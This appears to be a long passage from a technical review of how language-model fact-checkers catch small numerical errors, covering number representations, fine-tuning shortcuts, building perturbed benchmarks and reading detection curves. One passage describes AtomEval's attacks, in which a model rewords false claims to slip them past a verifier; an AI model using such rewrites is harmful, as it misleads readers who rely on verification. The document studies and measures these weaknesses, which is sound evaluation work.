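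Other researchers have studied how models represent the size of numbers internally. This work goes back to at least 2019, when, according to Aarnes and Setty, Eric Wallace and colleagues found that embeddings represent numbers inconsistently. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) is named after the observation that the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging. In the language models it examines, the logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between internal vectors, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits. A logarithmic scale puts large numbers closer together, so 1,000 and 1,010 are as close as 100 and 101.

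*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity. On numbers from scientific papers, the probe estimated size from the activity of the model Mistral-7B with a median error of 19%. A verifier that had only this signal could not reliably tell $24.9 million from $28 million, let alone from $24.8 million.

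But a verifier has more than this signal. Using both probes and interventions on the model, Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models also store each digit separately, in a circular form like a position on a clock face with ten hours. This fits the errors they describe, which tend to be scattered across the digits of an answer rather than clustered around its value. A digit-by-digit code keeps 24.8 and 24.9 distinct. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, go further and report that models often learn accurate number vectors built from wave-like patterns. They argue that any measure of how well a model encodes numbers has to account for that shape. A probe that assumes a straight line may therefore make the model's numbers look less precise than they are.

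This work makes it unlikely that a capable model accepts "$24.8 million" simply because it has no record of the last digit, but the model may still fail to use that record. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on patients' vital signs. Most scored above 85% when they only had to find a value, but some scored below 15% on tasks that involved comparing or aggregating values. This suggests that a fact-checker's weak step comes after the model has found the right number.

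Deng and colleagues tried to measure the gap between a model storing a number and using it. They report that values are easier to read from the embeddings of older models, which did worse on the actual task. The comparison isn't usable, because the scores behind it are all above 1, and a measure of explained variation can't exceed 1. The likely cause is that the vectors had more dimensions than there were test sentences, which breaks the formula they used.

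*The Validation Gap* (2025), the closest thing to a direct test of how models compare digits, studied four small models as they looked for errors in worked arithmetic. Some of their attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, responded to whether the digits of a calculated result matched those of the final answer. A wrong result that appears in both places passes this check, and the models often missed such errors. When the researchers altered the activity of a few of the heads, the models caught more of these errors.

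A fact-checker, by contrast, does need to know whether two numbers match, so the same component ought to help it catch "$24.8 million". The experiment shows that even small models can compare digits, but arithmetic exercises can't establish whether these heads are active when a model reads a claim and a 500-word article.

### A habit of confirming

A model may also have learned to judge claims without checking their numbers. Aarnes and Setty altered the numbers in true claims and tested a model on them, and it caught most of the altered claims. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ordinary fact-checking examples, it accepted nearly all of them. In the ordinary examples, a claim that looked like a true one always was true, so the model could get the right answer without comparing the figures.

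The model was trained on 2,434 false claims and only 931 true ones, so if it had simply learned to give the same answer every time, that answer would have been "false". It must have learned to use something that marks true claims but has little to do with the number.

Aarnes and Setty think the model confirms the surface form of the claim, but their test doesn't rule out that it has learned to judge by the tone of the evidence. They altered the claims but not the evidence, which came from fact-checking sites. They had removed the summaries that gave the verdict, but the rest of an article can still suggest whether its author thought the claim was true. A model that relied on tone would also give the same verdict before and after the claim was altered.

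Either way, the comparison before and after training is direct evidence that ordinary training data can teach a model to ignore numbers. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which haven't had this training. The fine-tuned model also accepted most claims in which a random number had replaced the real one, so the problem isn't limited to numbers that are almost right.

### Approximate equality in place of a bound

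A verifier trained on a better dataset can learn a different shortcut. A claim that a film earned "more than" a certain amount is true if the actual figure is higher, but the verifier may instead check whether the two figures are close, like a matcher that accepts any number within a set percentage of the right one.

Checking only whether two numbers are close fails near the bound in a claim such as "the film took more than $25 million". Takings of $24.9 million and $25.1 million are both within 0.4% of $25 million, so this shortcut gives the same verdict for both, although only the second makes the claim true. The shortcut also fails far from the bound. If the film took $80 million, the claim is true, but the shortcut would reject it because the two numbers are far apart.

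Aarnes and Setty's specially trained model took $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million". They infer that it had learned to check only whether numbers were close, because the altered numbers in its training data had moved away from the evidence and that check was enough to catch them. On claims with bounds, the model wrongly accepted claims about twice as often as it wrongly rejected them. Aarnes and Setty base their explanation on reading the cases that this model got wrong and the untrained one got right, and have not observed the shortcut inside the model. A prompt that spelled out the rule for bounds repaired about half the damage, which suggests that the model could apply the right test in some cases but did not do so by default.

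Embedding models also have trouble with numerical bounds. Deng and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of questions about values above and below a threshold, and the models did much better on "above". A model that evaluated the inequality should do about equally well in both directions. A bias towards larger numbers regardless of the question would produce this gap, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

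### Leniency about small differences

The last possibility is that the model finds both numbers, compares them correctly and treats the difference as unimportant. A sensible reader would often do the same. The basic prompt in both papers by Aarnes and Setty sets no tolerance, so the model has to apply its own.

For *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning that two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote before giving a verdict. They focused on false claims that the models accepted under the basic prompt but rejected when the prompt included examples of wrong numbers. One claim was that states such as Montana and Nebraska were getting more than $330,000 in federal money per COVID-19 case, and New York only about $13,200. The evidence gave $300,000 and $12,000. Under the basic prompt, Gemini mentioned the discrepancy in its reasoning but called the claim "essentially true, even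 with minor discrepancies". With the examples in the prompt, it cited the gap between $13,200 and $12,000 as its reason for rejecting the claim.

Both figures are 10% too high, which is too much to excuse as rounding. But the speaker's point that New York was getting far less than the other states still holds, because the ratio is 25 to 1 with either set of numbers. Gemini's first verdict is therefore defensible as a judgement of the argument, even though it is a bad check of the figures.

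Other reasoning went wrong in ways that have little to do with leniency:

- When the number in a claim had been replaced by a row of "#" marks, the models often looked up the missing figure in the evidence and then judged the completed claim.
- One claim gave 34,000 veterans where the evidence supported at most 23,000. Qwen noted the difference but went in circles for nearly 7,000 tokens, writing "23,000" 198 times and "34,000" 135 times. With the examples in the prompt, it rejected the claim in about 200.

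In general, Qwen reasoned for longer when it was wrong, writing 876 tokens on average, compared with 397 when it was right. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors, since harder claims would lead to both.

The added examples are a direct but rough test of leniency, because they imply a tolerance without stating one. For instance, one example labels the claim that the Eiffel Tower is 351 metres tall "false" because the evidence gives the height as 330 metres, which makes the claim 6% too high. The models saw the same claims and evidence under both prompts, yet many of their verdicts changed. A model that couldn't distinguish the numbers could not have changed its verdicts in this way.

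The same prompt also made the models reject more true claims. If it had made them better at comparing numbers, they should have improved on both true and false claims. Instead, the examples seem to have made the models stricter about all claims without making them better at telling true ones from false ones.

The written reasoning is only limited evidence of why the models made these errors. First, Aarnes and Setty selected errors that a stricter prompt had fixed, which are the ones most likely to come from leniency. Errors that persisted under both prompts may have other causes. Second, the text a model writes before its verdict is an incomplete record of the computation behind that verdict, and Aarnes and Setty had no access to the models' internals in this study.

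They could have examined the internals of the models in their 2026 paper, but they tested only the verdicts. They say they lack a mechanistic account of why training on altered numbers works. The trained models might attend more to the tokens that make up a number, represent "3.5%" and "three point five percent" in the same way, or use some other signal. To find out, somebody would have to trace individual numbers from the claim and the evidence through the model to the verdict, and alter the model's internal activity along the way, as *The Validation Gap* did for arithmetic.

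## Building a test set of near-miss errors

To measure how well a checker catches small errors, a tester needs wrong numbers at known distances from the right ones. Errors found in real documents seldom cover the whole range of sizes, so testers usually take correct claims and alter the numbers themselves. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose true claims, each with evidence that supports it.
2. In each claim, pick the number that decides the verdict.
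3. Replace it with wrong values at a ladder of distances, both above and below the true one.
4. Make other edits that change how the number looks but leave the claim true.
5. Confirm the label of every edited claim.
6. Keep the original claims, unedited, to measure the false alarm rate.

Most of this is easy to automate, but several steps can go wrong without leaving any sign in the final scores.

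### Choosing the claims and the numbers

The original claims have to be true because editing a false claim usually produces another false one, at an unknown distance from the truth. Aarnes and Setty's 2026 test set has 4,579 edited claims that still contain a value, and 3,221 of those were false before the edit. They sort their results by distance from the number in the original claim. If that number was already wrong, a small change to it doesn't make a near miss.

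True claims are scarce in fact-checking data because fact-checkers mostly write about false ones. The same test set started with 264 true claims and 615 false ones, and a Spanish set in the same paper had 200 true and 2,433 false. Official statistics and company accounts are better sources for a tester who needs thousands of true claims.

The edit also has to change the right number. In "unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020", a tester can test dates by changing the year or quantities by changing the rate, and should decide in advance which to do. The program that builds Panda's test of company accounts chooses a figure according to the accounting relation the edit is meant to break. It skips zeros, since changing zero by a percentage leaves it at zero.

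Another option is to keep the claim fixed and use evidence that has been revised. Aarnes and Setty do this with VitaminC, which pairs claims with a Wikipedia sentence before and after a revision. They kept only real revisions that changed a number, which gave them 5,227 pairs where one version supports the claim and the other refutes it. A person wrote both versions, so the text looks natural, and the verdict depends on the changed number. The drawback is that the tester can measure how far apart the numbers are but can't choose the distance.

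### A ladder of distances

Panda uses six distances: 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. For each altered document, the program copies a correct set of accounts, picks a figure v, draws a sign s at random (+1 or −1) and replaces v with

v′ = v + s × (m / 100) × |v|

where m is the distance in percent. It then records the type of error, the figure it changed, the old and new values, and m. The absolute value is there because accounts show some expenses and losses as negative numbers. With it, a positive s always raises the figure.

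The random sign stops a model from exploiting errors that always go the same way. The rule for spelled-out numbers in *NumPert* always adds 10%, so a checker that happened to be more likely to reject large numbers would score higher on that test than it should. A random sign still changes each document in only one direction, so if the budget allows, it is better to test every claim in both directions and compare the results directly.

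Each altered document contains exactly one error. If a document had two, a checker could catch the larger one, miss the smaller one, and still be scored as correct. Using single errors makes the test somewhat less realistic, because Panda notes that people who falsify accounts often change several figures together to keep them plausible.

The weak point of this design is the small number of unaltered accounts, 43 against 1,942 altered ones. A program that flagged everything would be 97.8% accurate. Few correct items also make for a rough false alarm rate. If a checker raises no false alarms on n correct items, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson method, which Panda uses) is

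3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 43 items that is 8.2%. Getting it below 1% takes about 380.

Those should be 380 different claims. Twelve edits of one claim share the same evidence, so a confusing passage may cause a checker to get all twelve wrong. Counting them as twelve independent results would make the scores look more precise than they are.

### Six kinds of edit

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty defined six ways to edit a number, which they used again in 2026. The first three in the table each have a version that keeps the claim true and one that makes it false. The other three only make it false.

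| Edit | Stays true | Becomes false | Can it produce a near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling out | "3.5%" → "three point five percent" | "3.5%" → "thirty-five percent" | Yes, at any distance |
| Approximation | "1,025 dollars" → "about 1000 dollars" | "1,025 dollars" → "about 1200 dollars" | Only outside the margin that "about" allows |
| Range | "25 percent" → "between 20 and 30 percent" | "25 percent" → "between 30 and 40 percent" | Yes, if one end is just past the true value |
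| Negation | – | "4%" → "−4%" | No |
| Masking | – | "3.5%" → "####" | No |
| Random replacement | – | "12" → "47" | Only by chance |

The examples don't always match the rules. "Thirty-five percent" is 900% too high, but according to the appendix of *NumPert*, the program raises a number by only 10% before spelling it out. For approximations, it multiplies the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 and then rounds, so most of those errors are around 40% or 50%. The error in a range is most naturally measured from the true value to the nearer end, which makes "between 30 and 40 percent" 20% off.

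Negation doesn't test closeness. The stated value is −t, so

d = |−t − t| / |t| = 200%

whatever the number is. This edit tests whether the checker notices a minus sign.

A masked claim's distance from the true value is undefined because the claim no longer contains a number. Masking tests whether the checker fills in the blank from the evidence and then marks the completed claim true. Labeling masked claims false is a convention. "Not enough information" would fit better, since evidence can't contradict a missing number, but Aarnes and Setty allow only true and false.

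Random replacement keeps only the number of digits. If the program picks evenly among the other three-digit numbers, a replacement for 500 has about an 11% chance of landing within 10% of it (100 values out of 899). The test set therefore contains few near misses and many gross errors, so the average score hides how well the checker handles near misses.

A score across all these edits mostly measures how well a fact-checker catches large errors. Of the 2,421 changed values whose distance from the original Aarnes and Setty could measure, 399, or about one in six, were within 10%. Testing for near misses therefore requires generating them deliberately.

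### Labels that follow from the edit

For *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty checked the edited claims by hand and removed the invalid ones. This is the safest method, but it takes a lot of work when each claim has a dozen edited versions.

The alternative is to use only edits that determine the label by themselves, as *Where the Verifier Fails* does with maths answers. Most of its 43 rewriting rules either always preserve an answer's value or always change it. For the others, the right verdict depends on what the checker is supposed to handle, such as answers with a unit attached, so Xin reports these separately and never counts them as errors. The rules produced 307,420 verdicts that could be scored without hand labelling. Xin also discards any edit that leaves an empty answer, and gives a checker no credit for rejecting a wrong answer if the checker crashed.

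The method suits maths because two answers are either equal or not. For claims in ordinary prose, a short program can still confirm the labels by applying the usual rules for rounding, bounds and hedges, as long as the checker's instructions state the tolerance for "about". If they don't, borderline approximations shouldn't affect the checker's score.

Some testers ask a language model to write the wrong answers instead, which makes mistakes in the test set much harder to find. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a study of how well models choose the more faithful of two answers. A length limit intended for one-letter verdicts was also applied to one of the models writing the wrong answers in Turkish, and cut those answers to a few words. One judge picked the correct answer 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% in English. The gap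 remained when Ballı increased the number of items from 50 to 500, but disappeared once the limit was fixed. Ballı found the fault by reading the raw answers, after none of the statistical checks had revealed it.

A fixed rule is easier to audit. Ballı wrote a program to replace the first number in each of 50 sentences and deliberately made it skip 20 of them without reporting it. Comparing each result with its original caught all 20 at no cost. But this comparison only finds edits that left the text unchanged. It would pass a change from "$24.9 million" to "24,900,000 dollars", which leaves the value the same, so a tester should compare the values as well as the text. Ballı also recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items per condition before calculating anything when a model has written the errors, but this is quick enough to do for any test.

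### One claim through the ladder

The example claim is "The film grossed $24.9 million", and the evidence gives the same figure. The table shows that figure changed by each of Panda's six distances in both directions, rounded to one decimal place like the original. The last row adds a tenfold error in each direction to check whether the verifier reads the number at all.

| Intended distance | Below | Above | Actual distance |
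|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $24.8 million | $25.0 million | 0.4% |
| 1% | $24.7 million | $25.1 million | 0.8% |
| 2% | $24.4 million | $25.4 million | 2.0% |
| 5% | $23.7 million | $26.1 million | 4.8% |
| 10% | $22.4 million | $27.4 million | 10.04% |
| 20% | $19.9 million | $29.9 million | 20.1% |
| Tenfold | $2.5 million | $249.0 million | 90% below, 900% above |

Rounding changes how far each wrong number is from the correct one, so the tester should record the actual distance after rounding. Here the 10% errors come out at 10.04%, just outside a band that ends at 10%.

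It is better to leave "$25.0 million" out of the test set. The final zero implies precision to the nearest $0.1 million, which makes the figure false, but "$25 million" would be a correct rounding, and many careful readers wouldn't insist on the difference.

The number of digits in a claim also limits how small an error can be. For $24.9 million, the smallest possible error is one unit in the last digit, or 0.4%. An error of 0.1%, about $0.02 million, would disappear in rounding. Testing errors below 0.4% requires claims with more digits, such as exact counts.

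The next step is to vary the form of the number. Each false version below differs from the true value by 0.8% and is paired with a true version.

| Form | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | "$24.9 million" | "$24.7 million" |
| Words | "twenty-four point nine million dollars" | "twenty-four point seven million dollars" |
| Range | "between $24.7 million and $25.1 million" | "between $25.1 million and $25.5 million" |
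| Bound | "more than $24.7 million" | "more than $25.1 million" |

The two bounds are equally far from $24.9 million, so the last row will expose a checker that measures only how close the numbers are. Approximations can't go in this table, because "about $25.1 million" is true if "about" allows 2%. A false approximation has to be further away, such as "about $26 million", which is 4.4% too high.

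### Edits that leave traces

An altered number can look odd even before anyone checks it. In Panda's accounts, a rise of 0.5% turned $532 million into $534.66 million, while the figures around it were in whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, flagged all 62 altered accounts in its sample, and its explanations sometimes mentioned the decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures to whole millions, the model's recall fell from 100% to 79.0% (49 of 62). It raised no false alarms in either version.

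The missing decimals probably account for most of that drop, although rounding can also shrink or remove a small error. The effect varied by model. Qwen 3 235B fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66.1%. A test with visible traces can therefore inflate scores and change how models compare.

The same thing happens with other edits. In one example, *NumPert* replaces "100,000" with "423,823", which turns a round number into one with six significant digits. A model could learn to distrust such numbers without looking at the evidence. Giving the new number the same format and precision as the old one is an easy way to prevent some of this.

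A sham edit changes the text in the same way as a real edit but leaves the meaning alone, like a placebo in a drug trial. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used sham edits in *What Proves You Wrong* to test a model that judges research proposals. They damaged one part of a proposal, such as its choice of metric, and had the model compare the result with the original. They then repeated the comparison with a harmless rewrite in a matching style. For each of the three parts they tested, all 40 comparisons with a harmless rewrite ended in a tie, while the model tended to choose the original over a damaged version. Rewriting alone therefore didn't explain the model's choices.

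Wang and colleagues weren't testing numbers, but the idea carries over easily. In the company accounts, a sham edit would print an unaltered figure as "$532.00 million". For the film, "twenty-four point nine million dollars" is the sham for "twenty-four point seven million dollars". A tester can then calculate

net detection = share of altered claims flagged − share of sham edits flagged

If a checker flags 90% of the wrong spelled-out numbers and 30% of the correct ones, its net detection is 60 points. Its recall of 90% overstates how well it detects errors, because it flags some numbers just for being spelled out.

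### Errors in the answer key

Sometimes the altered number is missing from the text the checker receives. In 119 of Panda's altered accounts, the figure that the program had changed did not appear in the text version, so no reader could have found the error. Panda relabelled these as "not enough information" and left them out of the scores for language models. A similar fault can happen with fact-checking articles when software shortens a long passage to fit a model's limit and cuts the sentence with the number. Test builders can catch these cases by searching the final text that goes to the checker for both the stated and the true value.

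Missing context can also cause false alarms on correct items. GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of the 43 unaltered accounts. For Cisco, it added up cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the mismatch with the $35.0 billion listed for current assets. The sum was right, but the simplified accounts left out Cisco's other current assets. Panda's instructions listed sums of this kind to check, so the test may have encouraged the mistake.

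An edit can also leave the claim true. One example in Aarnes and Setty's 2026 paper changes "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed", which they class as changing the value. The new version is misleading but still literally true, because anything over 30 million is also over 15 million. A checker that accepts it would lose a point for a defensible answer. For claims with bounds, the ladder should therefore start from the value in the evidence, not the number in the claim.

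Even a few such cases set a limit on what the test can measure. If a share u of the supposedly false claims are really true,

measured recall = (1 − u) × recall on the false ones + u × false alarm rate on the true ones

With u at 5%, a perfect checker scores 95%. A checker that scores 100% must have wrongly rejected some true claims.

The distortion can be much larger when a language model does the rewriting. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which a model rewords a false claim to get it past a verifier. An attack usually counts as successful if the verifier no longer calls the claim false. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, when the evidence gave 2007. Mistral-7B changed the year to 2007 and added a rumour that filming took place in 2005. The verifier changed its verdict, so the attack counted as a success, even though the rewrite had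 corrected the error it was supposed to hide.

To catch such cases, Cen and colleagues split the original claim into basic statements, including details such as dates and quantities, and check whether each one still follows from the rewrite. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 0.27%, or one claim out of 375. The method that produced those rewrites works by removing or weakening details, so a large drop is unsurprising. The automatic check agreed with human reviewers on 87.5% of 400 rewrites, but the reviewers judged about a fifth of the rewrites it passed to be invalid.

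Finally, the labels may have been wrong before anyone edited the items. Seo and colleagues checked the labels of 1,749 benchmark items by having four language models judge each one. When a model disagreed with the label, three further automated reviews checked its reasoning, and people then inspected the 344 items where the reviews found no fault. These were the 159 ambiguous items, 117 with wrong labels and only 68 that the models had misjudged. After the corrections, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth among nine models.

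This is an efficient way to find bad labels, but it can miss near-miss errors because it never sends an item to a person if all four models agree with the label. Suppose a benchmark labels "$25.4 million" as true when the evidence gives $24.9 million. If all four models accept small differences, nobody will check the label, and every step of a ladder built on that claim will start from the wrong value. So before making any edits, a person or a simple program should compare the number in each source claim with the number in its evidence.

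## Measuring how detection falls as errors get smaller

A tester can run the checker on the ladder of wrong numbers, count how many it flags at each distance from the correct number, and plot the results as a detection curve. Panda calls such a curve "psychometric-style" because psychologists draw similar curves for human senses, such as one showing the share of tones a listener hears at each volume.

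### Drawing and reading the curve

Suppose a checker judges 100 true claims, plus one altered version of each claim at five distances. The counts here are invented.

| Relative distance | Claims flagged, out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1% | 18 | 11.7% to 26.7% |
| 2% | 30 | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| 5% | 70 | 60.4% to 78.1% |
| 10% | 88 | 80.2% to 93.0% |
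| 20% | 94 | 87.5% to 97.2% |

Distance goes on the horizontal axis, preferably on a logarithmic scale, because a linear scale would crowd the near misses together at the left edge. The false alarm rate, 10% here, is measured on correct numbers, whose distance is zero. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so this rate can be drawn as a horizontal line instead.

Panda sums up a curve by the distance at which detection passes 50%, written m50. In the example this happens somewhere between 2% and 5%. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances on either side and r₁ and r₂ the recall at each, a straight line between the two points gives

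log m50 = log d₁ + (0.5 − r₁) / (r₂ − r₁) × (log d₂ − log d₁)

which comes to 3.2%. A numeric matcher with a 5% tolerance would have a curve that jumps from 0 to 100% at a distance of 5%, so its m50 is simply its tolerance.

The Wilson interval shows how far chance could have moved each point. For a share r of n claims it runs between

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler textbook interval, it doesn't shrink to nothing when a checker flags every claim or none. Reading m50 off the upper and lower ends of the intervals gives a rough range of 2.6% to 3.9%. With 100 claims per distance, a point near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and getting that down to 5 points takes about 380 claims.

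False alarms also affect m50, because the checker would have flagged some of the altered claims anyway. If it raises false alarms at random at a rate f, the share of errors it really detects is

(r − f) / (1 − f)

If f is 10%, the checker has to flag 55% of the altered claims to detect half the errors, which moves m50 to 3.5%. If f is 60%, it would have to flag 80%. A checker that flags everything has no m50 because its curve never drops below half.

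Pair accuracy is the share of claims at each distance for which the checker accepts the correct version and rejects the altered one. It counts both kinds of mistake, so a checker that flags everything scores zero. It is also stricter than ordinary accuracy. When Aarnes and Setty tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on VitaminC's pairs of Wikipedia revisions, it got 91.0% of individual verdicts right but got both verdicts right in only 84.3% of pairs.

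Coverage needs a column of its own. If a checker returns a usable verdict on a share c of the wrong numbers and flags a share r of those, its recall on all of them lies between

c × r and c × r + (1 − c)

The same model gave a usable verdict on only 175 of the 717 true Spanish claims that Aarnes and Setty had edited to make them false. It caught 73.7% of those 175, so its recall on all 717 could be anything from 18% to 94%. It gave no usable verdict on 75.6% of the 717, compared with 42.5% of the edited claims that were false to begin with. A single coverage figure for the whole test would hide this difference between the two groups.

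Sometimes the model answers but the software fails to read the answer. Under one prompt, the program Aarnes and Setty used to read the verdicts rejected 3,599 answers, 96.8% of which contained a valid verdict inside a longer response.

### Accuracy at six distances

Aarnes and Setty sorted 3,794 edited English claims by how far the new number was from the original. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, without special training, gave the right verdict. The intervals use the Wilson formula and assume every claim was answered, so they are slightly too narrow.

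| Distance from the original number | Claims | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (value unchanged) | 1,373 | 90.17% | 88.5% to 91.6% |
| Above 0, up to 10% | 399 | 87.99% | 84.4% to 90.8% |
| Above 10%, up to 25% | 345 | 90.11% | 86.5% to 92.8% |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | 661 | 94.14% | 92.1% to 95.7% |
| Above 50%, up to 100% | 513 | 94.06% | 91.7% to 95.8% |
| Above 100% | 503 | 96.69% | 94.7% to 97.9% |

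The model was wrong on 12.0% of the smallest changes and 3.3% of the largest, with a wide gap between the two intervals. This is good evidence that it handles small changes worse than large ones. The size of the effect is much less certain, because these figures measure accuracy rather than recall.

About 70% of the claims with a changed value were false before anyone edited them. A model can reject such a claim for reasons that have nothing to do with the new number, and Qwen3-8B was right on about 95% of them. Suppose the smallest band has the same mix and the model did equally well on its already-false claims. Then

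0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × recall = 88%

and recall on claims that the edit made false is about 72%. On this estimate the model missed more than a quarter of the real near misses, where the table suggests an eighth. Aarnes and Setty don't give the mix for each band, so the 72% is only a rough guide, but the correction almost certainly goes in this direction.

The first row has a similar problem. It mixes true and false claims, so its 9.8% error rate is not a false alarm rate. The model's false alarm rate on unedited true claims was 13.7%.

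The table also leaves out answers without a readable verdict. Averaged over the types of edit, these made up 17.9% of the answers on claims that had turned from true to false, which matter most here, and 11.9% of the answers on claims that had stayed false.

The last row should include percentages with a minus sign added, since they are 200% off. But that row has at most 17 wrong verdicts, and the model accepted about 32 negated percentages from true claims alone. Most of these must be in another row or among the 785 edited claims that Aarnes and Setty couldn't place at any distance. If they were in the last row, accuracy on the largest changes would look worse and the slope would be gentler.

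The table also gives little evidence about the smallest errors. Its narrowest band covers changes of up to 10%, and many of them are probably close to 10%, because one of the editing rules adds exactly that much. The model may do considerably worse on an error of 1%.

### Scores by type of edit

*NumPert* reports in its abstract that accuracy dropped by up to 62%, even for leading models. Most of the large drops come from two edits that have little to do with near misses.

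The next table shows the share of claims that four models rejected under the basic prompt. The first row is the false alarm rate on unedited true claims. The other rows are recall on true claims edited to be false. Results for the first three models are from Aarnes and Setty's 2025 study, and those for GPT-5.4 Pro are from their 2026 paper, which uses almost the same test.

| Edit | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
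|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 14.6% | 12.7% | 23.9% | 21.9% |
| Wrong number, spelled out | 56.8% | 68.5% | 86.4% | 86.1% |
| Wrong approximation | 68.2% | 87.6% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Wrong range | 75.0% | 82.4% | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| Random replacement | 78.9% | 91.1% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Minus sign added | 25.5% | 62.7% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Number masked | 11.3% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 17.0% |

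GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 78.1% of the unedited true claims but rejected only 17.0% of the masked ones, a drop of 61 points. The drop for minus signs was 39 points. The model caught 86% to 93% of the errors from the other four edits, about 90% overall. Including masking and negation lowers its average to 74.0%.

The negation result also comes from only 51 claims. GPT-5.4 Pro caught about 20 of them, for a Wilson interval of 27% to 53%.

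The drop in accuracy from unedited true claims to altered ones is an awkward measure because it compares two different things. Accuracy on the true claims is 100% minus the false alarm rate, while accuracy on the altered ones is recall. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 17 points when the edit was a wrong approximation because the model rejects a lot of claims, including 24% of the true ones, not because the edit made the task easier.

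Detection rates are fairer to compare after subtracting how often a model rejects claims that remain true after the same kind of edit. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 86.1% of the wrong spelled-out numbers and 18.6% of the correct ones, so its net detection is 67.5 points. Its net detection is 69.7 points for approximations and 75.8 for ranges. The subtraction also narrows the gap between models. GPT-5 caught 30 points more of the wrong spelled-out numbers than GPT-4o-mini, but it also rejected more of the correct ones, so its lead in net detection is only 14 points.

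The errors in spelled-out numbers are the closest to near misses in the table, if the program followed its stated rule of adding 10%. GPT-5.4 Pro caught 86% of these errors and 90% of the random replacements, most of which are gross errors. With about 210 claims of each kind, the intervals are 81% to 90% and 85% to 94%, so the difference may well be due to chance. For this model, the results don't show a clear fall in detection as errors shrink to about 10%, and they provide almost no evidence about smaller errors.

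It is surprising that such a strong model misses a tenth of the random replacements. Some of these misses may come from faults in the test, such as evidence that doesn't settle the claim or a changed number that doesn't affect the verdict. GPT-5 scored within about 1.5 points of GPT-5.4 Pro on all four of these edits, which would make sense if such faults caused most of the remaining errors. Someone would have to read the missed claims to find out.

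An older test, *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025), rewrote claims about Wikipedia articles in 16 ways that were meant to leave the verdict unchanged, including turning digits into words. Spelling out numbers lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 47.2% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 72.7% to 70.2% for Mistral 7B and from 77.4% to 74.7% for Gemma 7B. Changing "did not" to "didn't" lowered Llama's accuracy almost as much, to 47.6%. BERT, an older model that the researchers had trained on the task, showed the same pattern, with 81.6% for spelled-out numbers and 81.4% for contractions. Llama and BERT therefore seem to have been sensitive to any change in wording, not to numbers in particular. The test doesn't measure whether models catch near misses, because none of the edits was meant to make a claim false.

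### Checkers that flag everything

High recall is easy to get if false alarms don't count. Panda gave language models a checklist of accounting relations and 105 sets of company accounts, 43 correct and 62 with one altered figure. Fourteen models completed the test.

| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 29.1 points |
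| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 19.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 14.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 4.7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 3.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts, and seven flagged every set of accounts they saw. On recall alone, those seven tie for first with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemma 3 27B comes last. But Gemma comes second when the models are ranked by recall minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy isn't much better than recall as a guide, since a model that flags everything would score 59% on this test.

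Sonnet 4's perfect recall owes something to the stray decimals in the altered figures, and it fell to 79% on the rounded ones.

GPT-4.1's false alarms mostly came from treating simplified accounts as complete, the same mistake it made with Cisco. Panda read the model's explanations for the 41 correct accounts it had flagged. The arithmetic was right in 39 of them, so a calculator wouldn't have helped.

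The checklist may have encouraged this mistake, so Panda also wrote a version that warns about missing items, but has not compared the models on it. MiniMax M2.5 did flag every correct set of accounts under two other prompts, one without a checklist, but that is only one model. The results are best read as the behaviour of these models with this prompt, and don't show that GPT-5.5 can't check accounts.

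Panda also broke down recall by the size of the error, but these figures can mislead without a false alarm rate. Qwen 3 235B caught all 16 errors below 1%, 14 of 16 between 1% and 5%, and 14 of 15 in each of the two larger bands. Its perfect recall on the smallest errors is weak evidence that it is good at finding them, because it also flagged 74% of the correct accounts. At that rate, it would have caught about 12 of those 16 errors without noticing them. The seven models that flagged everything had 100% recall at every error size. Each band also contains few errors, so the estimates are imprecise. Even 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true recall of 81%, and the interval for 14 out of 16 runs from 64% to 97%.

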